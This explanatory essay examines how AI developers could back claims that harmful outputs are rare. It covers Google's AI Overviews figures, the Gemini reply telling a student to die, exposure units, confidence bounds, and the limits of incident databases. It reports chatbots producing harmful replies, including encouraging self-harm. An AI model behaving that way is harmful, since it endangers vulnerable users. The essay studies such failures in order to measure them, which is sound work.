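# How AI developers could substantiate claims that a harmful output is rare

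## What does a company claim when it calls a harmful output rare?

A frequency claim is a public statement about how often a system produces a given kind of output. Developers of chatbots and AI search tools often make such claims after a viral failure, a harmful output that became widely known because someone published it. The company says the output was rare, isolated or unrepresentative, and its critics say such outputs happen constantly. Both are inferring a frequency, often from observations that cannot support one. It is hard to say who is right until someone specifies what to count and how to look for it.

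Google made one of the more specific claims of this kind in May 2024, soon after it gave all its US users AI Overviews, which are summaries written by a language model and shown with the ordinary search results. Within days, people were posting screenshots of bad overviews. One suggested mixing about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue into pizza sauce to keep the cheese on, and another recommended eating rocks for their minerals. A spokesperson first said these were "generally very uncommon queries", Roytburg (2024) reported in *The 'Google bombing' 2000s trend is back*. On May 30, according to PPC Land, Liz Reid, then Google's head of Search, wrote in a longer explanation that Google had found violations of its content policies on "less than one in every 7 million unique queries" that returned an overview.

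That is much easier to examine than "very uncommon". It still leaves a good deal open.

### Taking Google's sentence apart

The numerator is the number of policy violations, which Reid described as information that is potentially harmful, obscene "or otherwise violative". Google's policies for Search features forbid, among other things, content that could directly facilitate serious and immediate harm, hateful or sexually explicit content, and content that contradicts scientific or medical consensus, but they have no general rule against factual error. The glue recipe arguably breaks the harm rule or the consensus rule, but Google did not say whether it had counted it. The company handles accuracy separately. Reid wrote that overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets, an older feature that shows key information from web pages, but gave no figure for either. Google's *AI Overviews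 and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) lists factuality as one of several quality measures, apart from the content policies.

A later test gives some idea of how much this choice can affect the reported rate. The New York Times commissioned the AI startup Oumi to run 4,326 Google searches using SimpleQA, a benchmark for factual accuracy. According to Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews*, the overviews were correct 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026. The February error rate of 9% is about 630,000 times Google's figure of one in 7 million. Google and Oumi counted different failures on different queries almost two years apart, so the two figures do not contradict each other.

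Oumi also checked whether the linked sources fully supported each correct answer. They did not for 37% of the correct answers in October and 56% in February. If an answer fails when it is wrong or its links do not fully support it, the failure rate rose from about 46% to about 60%, while the rate of wrong answers fell from 15% to 9%. Google and a critic could therefore use the same test to make opposite but truthful claims about whether the answers had improved, because each could define failure differently.

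The figure's meaning depends as much on how Google found violations as on what it counted as one. Reid gave the figure directly after a remark about monitoring feedback and external reports. If Google counted a violation only when somebody complained, the figure leaves out every bad overview that went unreported, including those that users believed. If reviewers checked a random sample of queries, the figure would be much stronger evidence. Google did not say which it did. A process that catches only one violation in ten would turn a true rate of one in 700,000 into a reported rate of one in 7 million.

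News coverage quickly dropped the qualification. A subheading in Search Engine Land's *Google explains how it is improving its AI Overviews* attributed to Google the claim that only one in every 7 million unique queries resulted in a violation, omitting "found" and "less than". The Decoder kept "less than" but referred to searches instead of unique queries, which changes the unit.

Google did not define "unique query", but it presumably means a distinct search text, counted once however many people type it. If so, a bad overview that 100,000 people saw after typing the same words counts as one failure, the same as a bad overview that one person saw. The rate per search could therefore be higher or lower than the rate per unique query, depending on how popular the failing queries are. TechSpot reported that the same query can return different overviews seconds apart, so a query may fail for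 one user and pass for the next, and Google would need a rule for counting such queries.

The figure also covers only queries "on which AI Overviews appeared". Excluding other queries is reasonable, since an overview that doesn't appear can't harm anyone. But Google sets the rules for where overviews appear, and it added restrictions after the May failures, so the set of queries counted changes whenever Google changes those rules.

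Reid also said that "practically no one" had asked the rocks question before the screenshots spread. Pixel Envy's *Google Comments on Its Sloppy Summaries* objected that Google promotes the feature precisely for long and unusual requests. The objection seems right, because odd queries are common as a class even though each one is rare. Search Engine Journal's *Google Revisits 15% Unseen Queries Statistic In Context Of AI Search* repeats Google's statement that 15% of the queries it sees are new. Search Engine Land's *Google now sees more than 5 trillion searches per year* estimates that Google handles about 14 billion searches a day, so roughly 2 billion of them would be new.

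Finally, Google did not say what period the figure covered. Overviews had been on general release for about two weeks, after a trial that began in May 2023 under another name. The figure might cover those two weeks, the two weeks and the trial, or only the days after Google made the "more than a dozen technical improvements" that Reid described. A rate measured after those improvements would be weak evidence of how common the answers that caused the complaints had been.

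### The five parts of a frequency claim

These gaps correspond to the five things that anyone making a frequency claim has to specify:

- **The failure:** what counts as a bad output, and how bad it has to be.
- **The unit of exposure:** what the denominator counts, such as messages, conversations, distinct queries or weekly users.
- **The population:** whose use, of which product and on which topics.
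- **The period:** the dates, and the version of the system running on them.
- **The method of detection:** how anyone would have noticed a failure.

A rate is the number of failures (the numerator) divided by the number of opportunities to fail (the denominator). Companies rarely examine every opportunity, so they examine a sample, a smaller set meant to represent the whole. Google Trends, a public tool for comparing the popularity of searches, uses a sample because Google says it handles too many searches, billions a day, to process them all quickly. A sample is representative only if the selection method does not favour some cases over others, and random selection is the usual safeguard. The grader is the person or model that decides whether each sampled output is a failure.

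Even with a perfect grader and a fair sample, the true rate remains uncertain. If reviewers find no failures in a random sample of answers, the true rate may be zero, or it may be just low enough for the sample to have missed every failure. The upper confidence bound, usually set at a 95% confidence level, is the highest rate still compatible with this result. Loosely, if the true rate were above the bound, a result this good would turn up less than 5% of the time. The same result from a larger sample would give a lower bound. Google's "less than" resembles such a bound, but it could equally be a rounded count of known cases.

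The Oumi test is better documented than Google's claim, with the definition of failure, the unit, the questions, the months and the grading all on record. Its weakness is the population of searches it represents. Google objected that the benchmark was flawed and did not reflect what people actually search for, and its fuller reply in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) also challenged the grader, itself an AI model. The objection about population is a fair criticism of how the press then used the result. TechSpot, for instance, applied an error rate of about one in ten to some 5 trillion searches a year and got more than 57 million wrong answers an hour. That assumes that every search returns an overview and that everyday searches produce errors as often as benchmark questions do.

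Google had used the same argument in 2024, when the marketing firm BrightEdge estimated that overviews had fallen from 84% of search results to 15%. A Google spokesperson told Fortune that BrightEdge's queries were not a representative sample of search traffic. That objection is fair, but Google has not shown how it chose the queries behind its own figure.

Many claims are even vaguer. Google told The Conversation, in a remark reproduced by the ADM+S Centre, that the "vast majority" of overviews provide accurate information. The claim gives no number, unit or period, so it is hard to imagine a plausible test result that would refute it. Oumi's 91% is arguably consistent with it. "Rare" is no better defined for AI outputs, although on European drug labels it means a fixed numerical range.

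### How the unit changes the percentage

Suppose a chatbot has 1 million users in a given week. Each user has ten conversations, and the chatbot sends ten messages in each conversation. Of these messages, 1,000 are harmful. They cluster, as failures often do, in 500 conversations held by 400 people.

| Unit of exposure | Failures | Opportunities | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message | 1,000 | 100 million | 0.001% (1 in 100,000) |
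| Conversation | 500 | 10 million | 0.005% (1 in 20,000) |
| Weekly user | 400 | 1 million | 0.04% (1 in 2,500) |

The highest rate is forty times the lowest, and all of them are correct. If one harmful reply can do lasting damage to a person, the rate per user is probably the most informative. The rate per message is suited to comparing two versions of the model on the same prompts. A company can also publish more than one rate, as OpenAI did with its mental-health figures.

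The share of users affected also depends on the length of the period. If a different 400 people met the failure every week, about 2% of the million users would have met it within a year. If it were always the same 400, the yearly figure would still be 0.04%, but the company would have a different problem to solve, because the failure would keep recurring for the same people.

A 2025 engineering fault at Anthropic shows how one problem can have several rates, depending on what is counted, when, and on which platform. Some requests to the company's Claude Sonnet 4 model went to the wrong servers, which degraded answers but did not make them harmful in the sense used here. According to an unofficial copy of Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the fault affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% at the peak. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming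 tool, had at least one message misrouted. On Google Cloud's platform, the share of requests affected was below 0.0004%.

The number of people harmed depends on scale as well as the rate. If the invented chatbot grew to a billion weekly users and nothing else changed, the failure would reach 400,000 people a week at the same 0.04%. Briefly's *How often do AI chatbots lead users down a harmful path?* quotes researchers who studied conversations with Claude as saying that "even a very low rate affects a substantial number of people". An individual user needs the percentage to judge their own risk, and a regulator or a hospital would want the count.

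If each of Google's 14 billion daily searches were a distinct query that returned an overview, one violation in 7 million would mean about 2,000 violations a day. Not every search meets those conditions, and nobody outside Google can calculate the actual number without knowing how often people repeated the queries that produced violations.

### Three meanings of "one-off"

Companies also call a failure "isolated" or "a one-off", which can mean that nobody can reproduce it, that it is infrequent across all traffic, or that engineers have found and removed its cause. A failure can meet one of these descriptions without meeting the others.

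Google made more than one of these claims after its chatbot Gemini told a graduate student in November 2024 that they were a burden on society and asked them to die. Tom's Guide's *Gemini under fire after telling user to 'please die'* reproduces a statement in which Google said this appeared to be "an isolated incident specific to this conversation" and that it was still investigating. Fox Business' *Google AI chatbot tells user to 'please die'* later reported that Google had concluded there was no systemic problem and had acted to prevent similar responses. But TechRadar's *Did Google's Gemini AI spontaneously threaten a user?* reports that Google also told the press that language models "can sometimes respond with non-sensical responses" and that this was an example, which sounds more like a known type of failure than an isolated one.

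To support the claim that nobody can reproduce an output, a company would have to rerun the full conversation many times with the same model version and settings. A few attempts prove little because chatbots normally choose their words partly at random. If a prompt produces a harmful reply once in a hundred tries, ten reruns will all be harmless about 90% of the time. When the company closes the conversation, as Google did with the Gemini exchange to protect users, outsiders can retype the prompts but can't continue the original conversation.

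Whether a failure can be reproduced is also weak evidence of how often it occurs. A prompt that fails on every attempt may be one that almost nobody types, while a failure that no one can repeat on demand may occur in thousands of unrelated conversations. To support the claim that the failure is rare, the company needs a rate with all five parts specified. It can't get one by studying the viral conversation more closely, and must look for the same kind of failure in other people's conversations.

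To support the claim that the cause is gone, engineers should be able to produce the failure with the suspected cause in place, show that it stops when they remove the cause, and check that it doesn't return in real use. Anthropic's 2025 account comes fairly close to this. Willison (2025) quotes the company attributing the degraded answers to three infrastructure bugs, which it had since resolved, and the postmortem gives dates for both the bugs and the repairs. But a fault that affected 16% of a model's requests at its peak was not rare. In the Gemini case, Google reported a remedy without naming a cause, since "non-sensical" describes the reply but does not explain it.

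The glue recipe shows that a repair can be incomplete. Reid traced such advice to discussion forums, and Google limited the use of material from them. Roytburg reported in June 2024 that The Verge had still got the glue answer, this time with a citation to a Business Insider article about the original error. When Fortune's reporters tried searches on pizza, cheese and glue, no overview appeared. Google may have fixed the problem in the meantime, or the two newsrooms may have typed different words.

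## How many observations does it take to show that a failure is rare?

If a perfect grader finds no failures in a random sample of messages, the company can calculate the upper confidence bound on the failure rate from the sample size.

### When the sample contains no failures

Let p be the true failure rate and n the number of messages in the sample. Each message is free of the failure with probability 1 − p. If the messages are independent, meaning that a failure in one does not change the odds of a failure in another, the probability that all n are clean is (1 − p)^n. This probability falls as p rises, and the 95% upper confidence bound is the value of p at which it reaches 5%:

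(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound on p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

If 1,000 tests produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 0.3%. A chatbot with that failure rate would produce about 3 million failures in a billion messages, but would pass a 1,000-message test without a failure about one time in twenty.

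The rule became familiar through medicine, where Hanley and Lippman-Hand set it out in a 1983 article, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, return to one of its examples. A standard contrast agent, which radiologists give patients before a scan, causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 people. A new agent has caused none in 167 patients. The rule gives an upper bound of 3/167, or about 1.8%, on the new agent's risk, which is twelve times the known risk of the old one. An agent as risky as the old one would cause no serious reactions in 167 patients 78% of the time. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, made a similar point to surgeons who reported series of operations without a death or complication.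 They recommend the rule for samples above 30. In smaller samples it overstates the bound somewhat, giving 30% instead of 26% after ten cases without an event.

By the same rule, a company needs about 3N clean observations to support a claim that the rate is below 1 in N, so Google's "less than one in every 7 million" would take about 21 million. Google has more than enough searches to supply that sample, but at one minute per answer, grading it would take 350,000 hours. That is more than 4,000 people reading full time for two weeks, roughly how long AI Overviews had been on general release. If the figure did come from a sample, a model probably did most of the grading, and the model's mistakes matter a great deal at rates this small.

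### When reviewers find one or more failures

The rule of three no longer applies once a failure turns up. The usual replacement is the Clopper-Pearson interval, which two statisticians introduced in 1934. Its upper limit is the rate at which a sample would have only a 5% chance of containing as few failures as the reviewers found, or fewer. For one failure, that means solving

(1 − p)^n + n × p × (1 − p)^(n−1) = 0.05

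The first term is the probability of no failures and the second is the probability of exactly one. The solution is about 4.74/n, so a company that found one violation would need about 33 million observations to support Google's figure. For more failures, the analyst adds a term for each additional failure. Most statistical software can compute the upper limit directly, because it is the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters x + 1 and n − x, where x is the number of failures.

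The table shows roughly how many independent observations a company needs for each claim at 95% confidence.

| Claim | No failures found | One failure | Two failures | Five failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 | 10,500 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 | 105,000 |
| Below 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 470,000 | 630,000 | 1.05 million |
| Below 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4.7 million | 6.3 million | 10.5 million |

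These are one-sided bounds, which suit a claim that something is rare. Many programs instead report two-sided intervals, which allow a 2.5% chance of error at each end. With no failures, the upper limit is then about 3.7/n, so two companies with identical failure-free samples could publish bounds that differ by almost a quarter. The statistics software company GraphPad points out in *The meaning of "95% confidence" when the numerator is zero* that such an interval really has 97.5% confidence, because the true rate can't be below zero.

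Critics who dispute a claim of rarity need a lower limit on the failure rate. If a critic tests 1,000 randomly chosen prompts and finds one failure, the observed rate is 1 in 1,000, but the one-sided lower limit is only about 1 in 19,500. With no failures, the lower limit is zero. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) sampled a model's answers to a single prompt and saw no harmful answers at a moderate randomness setting and four at a higher one. They then developed a search that steers the model towards harmful continuations and adds up the model's own probabilities for the ones it finds. That total can't exceed the true probability of harm, so it is a valid lower limit even when ordinary sampling finds nothing. It applies to only one prompt, though, so a critic would still need to know how often people type that prompt.

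### Choosing an interval

The Clopper-Pearson interval's actual confidence level never falls below the stated one, but it is often noticeably higher, which makes the interval wider than necessary. According to *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013), it is by far the most widely used interval with this guarantee, although methodologists have often judged such intervals too conservative. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, call it "wastefully conservative" unless someone strictly needs the guarantee. They prefer narrower intervals whose actual confidence level matches the stated one on average but can fall somewhat below it at particular failure rates.

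Guaranteed coverage seems appropriate for a public claim about harm, since the main danger is understating the rate. The choice of method matters less when the sample contains no failures. Brown and colleagues found that the Jeffreys interval, one of their preferred methods, performs badly at certain rates very close to zero. To correct this, when a sample has no failures, they replace the interval's upper limit with the two-sided Clopper-Pearson limit.

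The confidence interval in most introductory textbooks, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is unsuitable here. The standard error is the square root of r(1 − r)/n, where r is the observed rate and n is the number of observations. With no failures, r and the standard error are both zero, so the formula implies that the failure is impossible.

Researchers disagree about how well this formula suits tests of language models. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommended standard errors of this kind to make reporting more rigorous. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, replied that these standard errors make results look more precise than they are when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals labelled 95% contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

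A few hundred observations would not be enough for rare failures either, because the accuracy of the textbook interval depends on the number of failures as well as the sample size. In an example from Brown and colleagues, where the true rate is 1 in 200, the interval contains that rate 94.5% of the time with 591 observations but only 79.2% of the time with 592. A sample of that size contains about three failures on average. If the true rate is one in a million, a sample of a million messages contains about one on average.

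An analyst who needs a single best estimate instead of a limit can use the Jeffreys estimate, (K + 1/2)/(N + 1), where K is the number of failures and N the number of observations. For no failures in 1,000 tests, it gives about 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used it at OpenAI to compare predicted failure rates with those observed after release. They measured each error as a ratio of the two rates. Without the Jeffreys estimate, a count of zero would have made that ratio infinite or undefined.

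The half failure that the Jeffreys estimate adds makes little difference when failures are common. With 50 failures in 1,000 observations, it raises the estimate from 5% to 5.04%. But when a sample contains no failures, the Jeffreys estimate is only a sixth of the rule-of-three bound, so a company that presented it as an upper bound would be claiming far more than its evidence supports.

### Messages that are not independent

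All of this assumes independent observations. Messages from one user often aren't, because the same person tends to return to the same topics and a conversation that has gone wrong tends to stay wrong. Survey statisticians estimate the loss of information with an effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would give equally precise results:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

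Here m is the number of messages from each user, and ρ is the correlation between failures in two messages from the same user. With 100 messages per user and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1 + 99 × 0.1, or 10.9. A million messages from 10,000 users then carry about as much information as 92,000 independent ones. If none of the million messages contains a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 31,000, instead of the 1 in 333,000 it would be if the messages were independent.

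The effect can be large. Miller measured it on DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage. Accounting for the shared passages roughly tripled the standard error, which is equivalent to losing about eight-ninths of the questions. On RACE-H, another reading test, the standard error rose by only 10%, so no single correction factor works for every dataset.

The company cannot estimate the correlation from a sample with no failures, and Miller's adjusted formula also gives a standard error of zero in that case. The company could borrow a correlation from a similar but more common failure, but it would have to assume that the two cluster alike. It could also count users instead of messages. If it chose the 10,000 users at random and none of them encountered the failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.03% of users over the period studied, however strongly failures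 correlate within each user's messages.

The company can avoid most of the problem by picking individual messages at random from a log of billions. Few will come from the same user, so the original arithmetic is approximately right for the messages in that log. The problem is much worse when reviewers read everything that a smaller number of users wrote.

Repeating prompts causes a similar loss. Suppose a company runs 1,000 prompts 1,000 times each and sees no failures. With a million clean answers, the average failure rate for those prompts is very probably below 1 in 333,000. But the company has sampled only 1,000 prompts. If about 0.3% of the prompts people type failed every time, it would still have had a 5% chance of choosing none of them.

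The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes the same distinction for benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. NIST's *New Report*, from February 2026, separates performance on a benchmark's questions from performance on the wider population of similar questions, and finds more uncertainty about the second. The agency urges evaluators to state which one they are estimating and what statistical assumptions they have made. It also sought comments until the end of March 2026 on draft guidance, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. According to Executive Gov, the draft recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors and not generalising results beyond a test's intended scope.

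### A system that changes during the count

A company that pools a year's messages estimates the average failure rate across every model version, safety filter and group of users in that year. That average can be correct even if the rate was much higher in one week. If a faulty update makes one answer in 1,000 harmful for a week and no answers are harmful in the other 51, the yearly rate is about 1 in 52,000, assuming equal traffic each week.

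Williams and colleagues found that failure rates often varied more during a single model's deployment than from one model to the next. They caution that updates to the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, could explain part of this. Whatever the cause, a sample from March that contains no failures is limited evidence about the failure rate in June.

Splitting the sample by week describes each week more accurately but gives a weaker bound. A million clean messages spread evenly over 50 weeks is 20,000 per week, which supports only "below 1 in 6,700" for any one week. To support the full sample's bound for every week, the company would have to review 50 times as many messages.

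### Many categories and convenient stopping points

A 95% bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low, and these chances add up when a company publishes many bounds. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. If 20 bounds each had an independent 5% chance of being too low, there would be a 64% chance that at least one was. To keep the overall chance under 5%, the analyst can allow each bound a 0.25% chance of being too low. The bound for a category with no observed failures then rises from 3/n to about 6/n, so the company needs about twice as many observations to support the same bound.

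Adding the bounds causes the opposite error. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining rule-of-three figures makes the result more pessimistic than the stated 5% level implies. If 1,000 messages contain no failures in any of 20 categories, adding the 20 bounds of 0.3% gives a combined bound of 6%. But since none of the messages failed in any category, the rule of three can be applied to all the categories at once, which puts the combined rate below 0.3%.

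Deciding when to stop based on the results also weakens a bound. Suppose the true rate is exactly 1 in 1,000 and a company hopes to show that it is lower. The company reviews about 3,000 messages and stops if it finds no failures, which happens 5% of the time. Otherwise it continues to about 4,740 messages and stops if it has found only one failure. The chance of wrongly concluding that the rate is lower is now 7.6%. If the company would also stop after finding only two failures in about 6,300 messages, the chance rises to 9.4%. Each sample would look adequate in the table above, but the table assumes that the company fixed the sample size in advance.

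Statisticians have developed bounds that remain valid whenever the analyst stops testing. One can think of such a bound as a gambler's bet against the claim that the failure rate is at least some value u. The gambler's money grows a little with each clean message and shrinks with each failure. The terms make the bet fair or unfavourable if the rate is u or higher, so the gambler would then have at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 20. If that happens, the analyst can rule out a failure rate of u or higher at 95% confidence, however often anyone has looked at the running total.

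The protection requires extra data. A gambler who stakes half the available money each time needs about 6,000 clean messages to rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000, twice as many as under a fixed plan. One failure raises the number to about 7,400. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) averages over many stake sizes and adapts the method to failure types that testing has not yet revealed. A company that wants to check its count every day could use a bound of this kind, or it could choose its sample size in advance and keep to it.

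### Using what the company already knows

The percentage in a 95% confidence bound describes how often the method gives a bound above the true rate over many samples. It is not the probability that the true rate is below the bound from one particular sample. To give that probability, an analyst needs a prior, a distribution that describes which rates seemed plausible before the sample. Bayesian statistics combines the prior with the data to produce an updated distribution, called the posterior.

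Analysts often choose a beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), as the prior for a failure rate because it makes updating simple. This prior has roughly the same effect as having already seen a failures and b clean observations. After r failures in n new observations, the posterior is Beta(a + r, b + n − r).

A flat prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After a clean sample of n observations, it gives a 95% bound of about 3/(n + 1), almost the same as the rule of three. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(1/2, 1/2), gives about 1.9/n. Statisticians use both priors to represent having little information, yet the bounds differ by more than a third, and this relative gap does not close as the clean sample grows. Winkler and colleagues show that other symmetrical priors can bring the bound arbitrarily close to zero.

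They conclude that no prior is neutral when a sample contains no failures, and that analysts should use what they know. A flat prior would be strange for a released chatbot, because it implies a 50% chance that more than half of all messages are failures. For the contrast agent, they tried a prior whose mean was the old agent's known risk, 0.15%, and which gave a 95% chance that the new agent's risk was below 0.75%. After the 167 clean cases, the bound was 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the rule-of-three figure.

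Winkler and colleagues also warn against using an upper bound in a calculation that needs an estimate. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negative results. Using the rule-of-three bound for the test's false-positive rate gave a 1.8% probability that she had the disorder. This supposedly cautious choice made the illness look less likely than using the mean of a posterior based on expert advice, which gave 5.3%. In the chatbot example, 3 million failures per billion messages is also an upper bound. A company planning how many incidents to handle would want the expected number, which after 1,000 clean tests is about 1 million with a flat prior and 500,000 with the Jeffreys prior.

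The main objection to informative priors is that, for very rare events, the bound can depend mostly on the prior. With a Beta(1, b) prior, the bound after n clean messages is about 3/(n + b). Suppose a company treats its experience with earlier models as equivalent to 20 million clean messages, then reviews 1 million messages from a new model. If all are clean, it can report a rate below 1 in 7 million, although the new data alone support only a bound of 1 in 333,000. The new sample is also unlikely to reveal that the prior is wrong. If the true rate were 1 in 2 million, more than three times the reported limit, a million messages would all be clean about 61% of the time.

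Bowyer and colleagues use flat priors for this reason, noting that a more specific prior can be arbitrary or unjustified. Winkler and colleagues would answer that ignoring good evidence also distorts the result. The disagreement is easier to settle in a particular case, because the answer depends on where the 20 million came from. If they are audited messages from an earlier model that behaves much like the new one, the company has a reasonable argument for counting at least some of them. If they only reflect its engineers' confidence, an outsider has little reason to accept them. If the company reports the 1 million and the 20 million separately, readers can recalculate the bound using whatever share of the earlier evidence they accept.

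## What does one viral example show about how often the failure happens?

The bounds in the previous section depend on choosing outputs without knowing which failed. People share a viral example because it failed, and usually because the failure was shocking. It proves that the failure can happen but doesn't show how often.

In November 2024, Gemini replied "please die" to Vidhay Reddy, a 29-year-old student in Michigan who was getting homework help on the challenges facing ageing adults, according to CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message*. TechRadar reported that his sister Sumedha, who was sitting next to him, shared the chat log on Reddit, where it went viral. Google acknowledged that the reply broke its policies, so there is little doubt that it was genuine.

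This reply became public partly for reasons unrelated to how often Gemini produces such replies. It was unusually cruel, it addressed the user directly, a second person saw it, and Gemini let users share a link to the conversation. If someone had read the same words alone and closed the window, the public would not have known. The siblings worried that such a message could lead someone who was alone and considering self-harm to harm themselves. Such a person may also be among the least likely to post it.

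Some Reddit users suspected that someone had manipulated Gemini into giving the reply. Reddy denied provoking it, while Fox Business reported that Google could not rule out a malicious attempt to do so. A provoked reply would still show that the failure is possible, but it would be weaker evidence about ordinary homework chats.

### Estimating total failures from reports

If every failure has the same chance of becoming public, a rough estimate of the total is

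total failures ≈ reports / chance that a failure is reported

Suppose people post one failure in 10,000. One post then suggests about 10,000 failures.

The interval around this estimate is very wide. If failures become public independently of one another, the number of posts approximately follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. For an observed count of one, McMaster University's *Confidence Intervals for the Mean of a Poisson Distribution* gives 95% limits of 0.0253 and 5.5716 for the expected count. Multiplying these by 10,000 gives a range of about 250 to 56,000 failures, so the upper limit is 220 times the lower. With six posts, the range would be 22,000 to 131,000, and the upper limit would be only six times the lower.

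Even the wide interval overstates how informative one post is, because it assumes that someone had decided to count posts about this failure before any appeared. People ask how often Gemini tells students to die only after there is a post about it, so the calculation should consider only failures that produced at least one post. The chance that such a failure produced exactly one post is 100% if it happened once and still 58% if it happened 10,000 times. The lower limit therefore drops to one occurrence, while the upper limit barely changes, at about 54,000.

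Suppose a chatbot produces 10,000 harmful replies in a year, each of a different kind, and users post one in 10,000 of them, so that on average one becomes public. The formula then gives a total of 10,000, which is correct for harmful replies in general but far too high for the kind that went viral, which happened once. The company could truthfully call that reply unique, and its critics would still be right that the chatbot had produced thousands of harmful replies.

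The chance that a failure gets posted is a bigger source of uncertainty than the small number of posts. The figure of one in 10,000 is invented. A single post would suggest 100 failures if the real chance were one in 100, and a million failures if it were one in a million.

Medical studies have measured how often harmful drug reactions are reported, and the rates vary widely. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, a review, cites a Canadian study of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction. Only 4% of them reached the national monitoring programme, so the number of reports would have to be multiplied by 25 to get the true total. In an Australian study of 81 patients with severe skin reactions to drugs, 71.6% of cases were reported, which gives a multiplier of 1.4. The first multiplier is about eighteen times the second, even though the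 reactions were similar and both countries had formal reporting systems.

Researchers could calculate these percentages because they had a count of cases that did not depend on the reports. Outsiders have no such count of a chatbot's failures. They would also need to know how much the chatbot is used to turn a total into a rate.

### Why incident databases have the same problem

Critics sometimes cite incident databases, which look more like a sample because they collect many cases. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms involving AI, lists the Gemini reply as a single entry, *Incident 845*. The entry has two news reports and a link to the conversation, but no information about how many conversations Gemini had or how many went wrong.

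The AI Incident Database's *Initial Collection Methodology* contrasts AI with US aviation, where the law requires companies to report accidents. AI has no such general requirement, so the database relies on incidents notorious enough for the popular or research press to cover. Its editors ask readers to treat its contents as "public incidents".

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters a harm must pass through to enter an incident database. Someone has to be able to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure and make a record that survives. The record then has to reach a person who reports it, the database has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the database's definition of an incident. The losses compound, so if each filter let through one case in five, about one in 15,600 would get into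 the database.

The filters also let some kinds of failure through more often than others. As an example of a case likely to get through, Mengesha and colleagues describe a US chatbot whose shocking output goes viral and prompts a company statement. This is almost exactly what happened with Gemini. Slow harms tend to be filtered out. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that emotional dependency and subtle persuasion rarely produce a single event that anyone could report. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which covers 1,901 incidents, adds that databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. A ranking of developers by number of incidents would therefore partly measure how closely journalists watch them.

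A rising count also doesn't show that failures are becoming more frequent. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, reports that incidents in the database rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the total for the first ten months of 2025 exceeded that for all of 2024. Daniel Atherton, one of the database's editors, told Booth that the increase partly reflects greater media scrutiny. The US Food and Drug Administration likewise lists publicity among the factors that affect voluntary reports of side effects, and warns against using those reports to calculate how common a side effect is. After a viral chatbot failure, users look for similar answers and journalists have a reason to write about them, so reports can surge even if the model hasn't changed.

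Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate these effects for conversations in which US users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot encouraged or failed to discourage them. They found two matching incidents, both suicides, in the AI Incident Database for 2024. They used OpenAI's published figures about ChatGPT and estimates of how many people use chatbots to estimate that there were about 2.4 million such conversations that year. If these figures are accurate, the database contained about one in 1.2 million of them.

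The 2.4 million figure is rough and probably too high. OpenAI had measured how often its models answered badly in deliberately challenging conversations, and the estimate applies those percentages to all such conversations on every company's chatbot. Most of the 2.4 million cases would also have been much less serious than the two deaths. But even if the estimate were a hundred times too high, the database would have included only about one in 12,000 cases.

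Compared with 2025, matching incidents rose from two to 12. The estimated number of harmful conversations rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, but the number of conversations in which people sought this kind of support tripled, from 4 million to 12 million. The share that went wrong fell from about 60% to 33%. Someone who counted only incidents would have concluded that the problem had grown sixfold. Mengesha and colleagues have medium confidence in their conclusion, which had a probability of 59% in their own simulation.

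Databases can also overcount. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that gathers news stories automatically. It contained 77 matches for 2025, but three individual cases remained after Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and general articles about the problem.

Incident records are still useful for studying how failures arise and how companies respond. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) uses the AI Incident Database to compare similar incidents that did and did not draw a response, but acknowledges that sampling bias heavily affects its statistics.

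### What rerunning the prompt shows

People who see a screenshot of a harmful output naturally want to try the same prompt. If the answer they get is harmless, they may conclude that the screenshot was fake, that the company has fixed the problem, or that the failure was a fluke.

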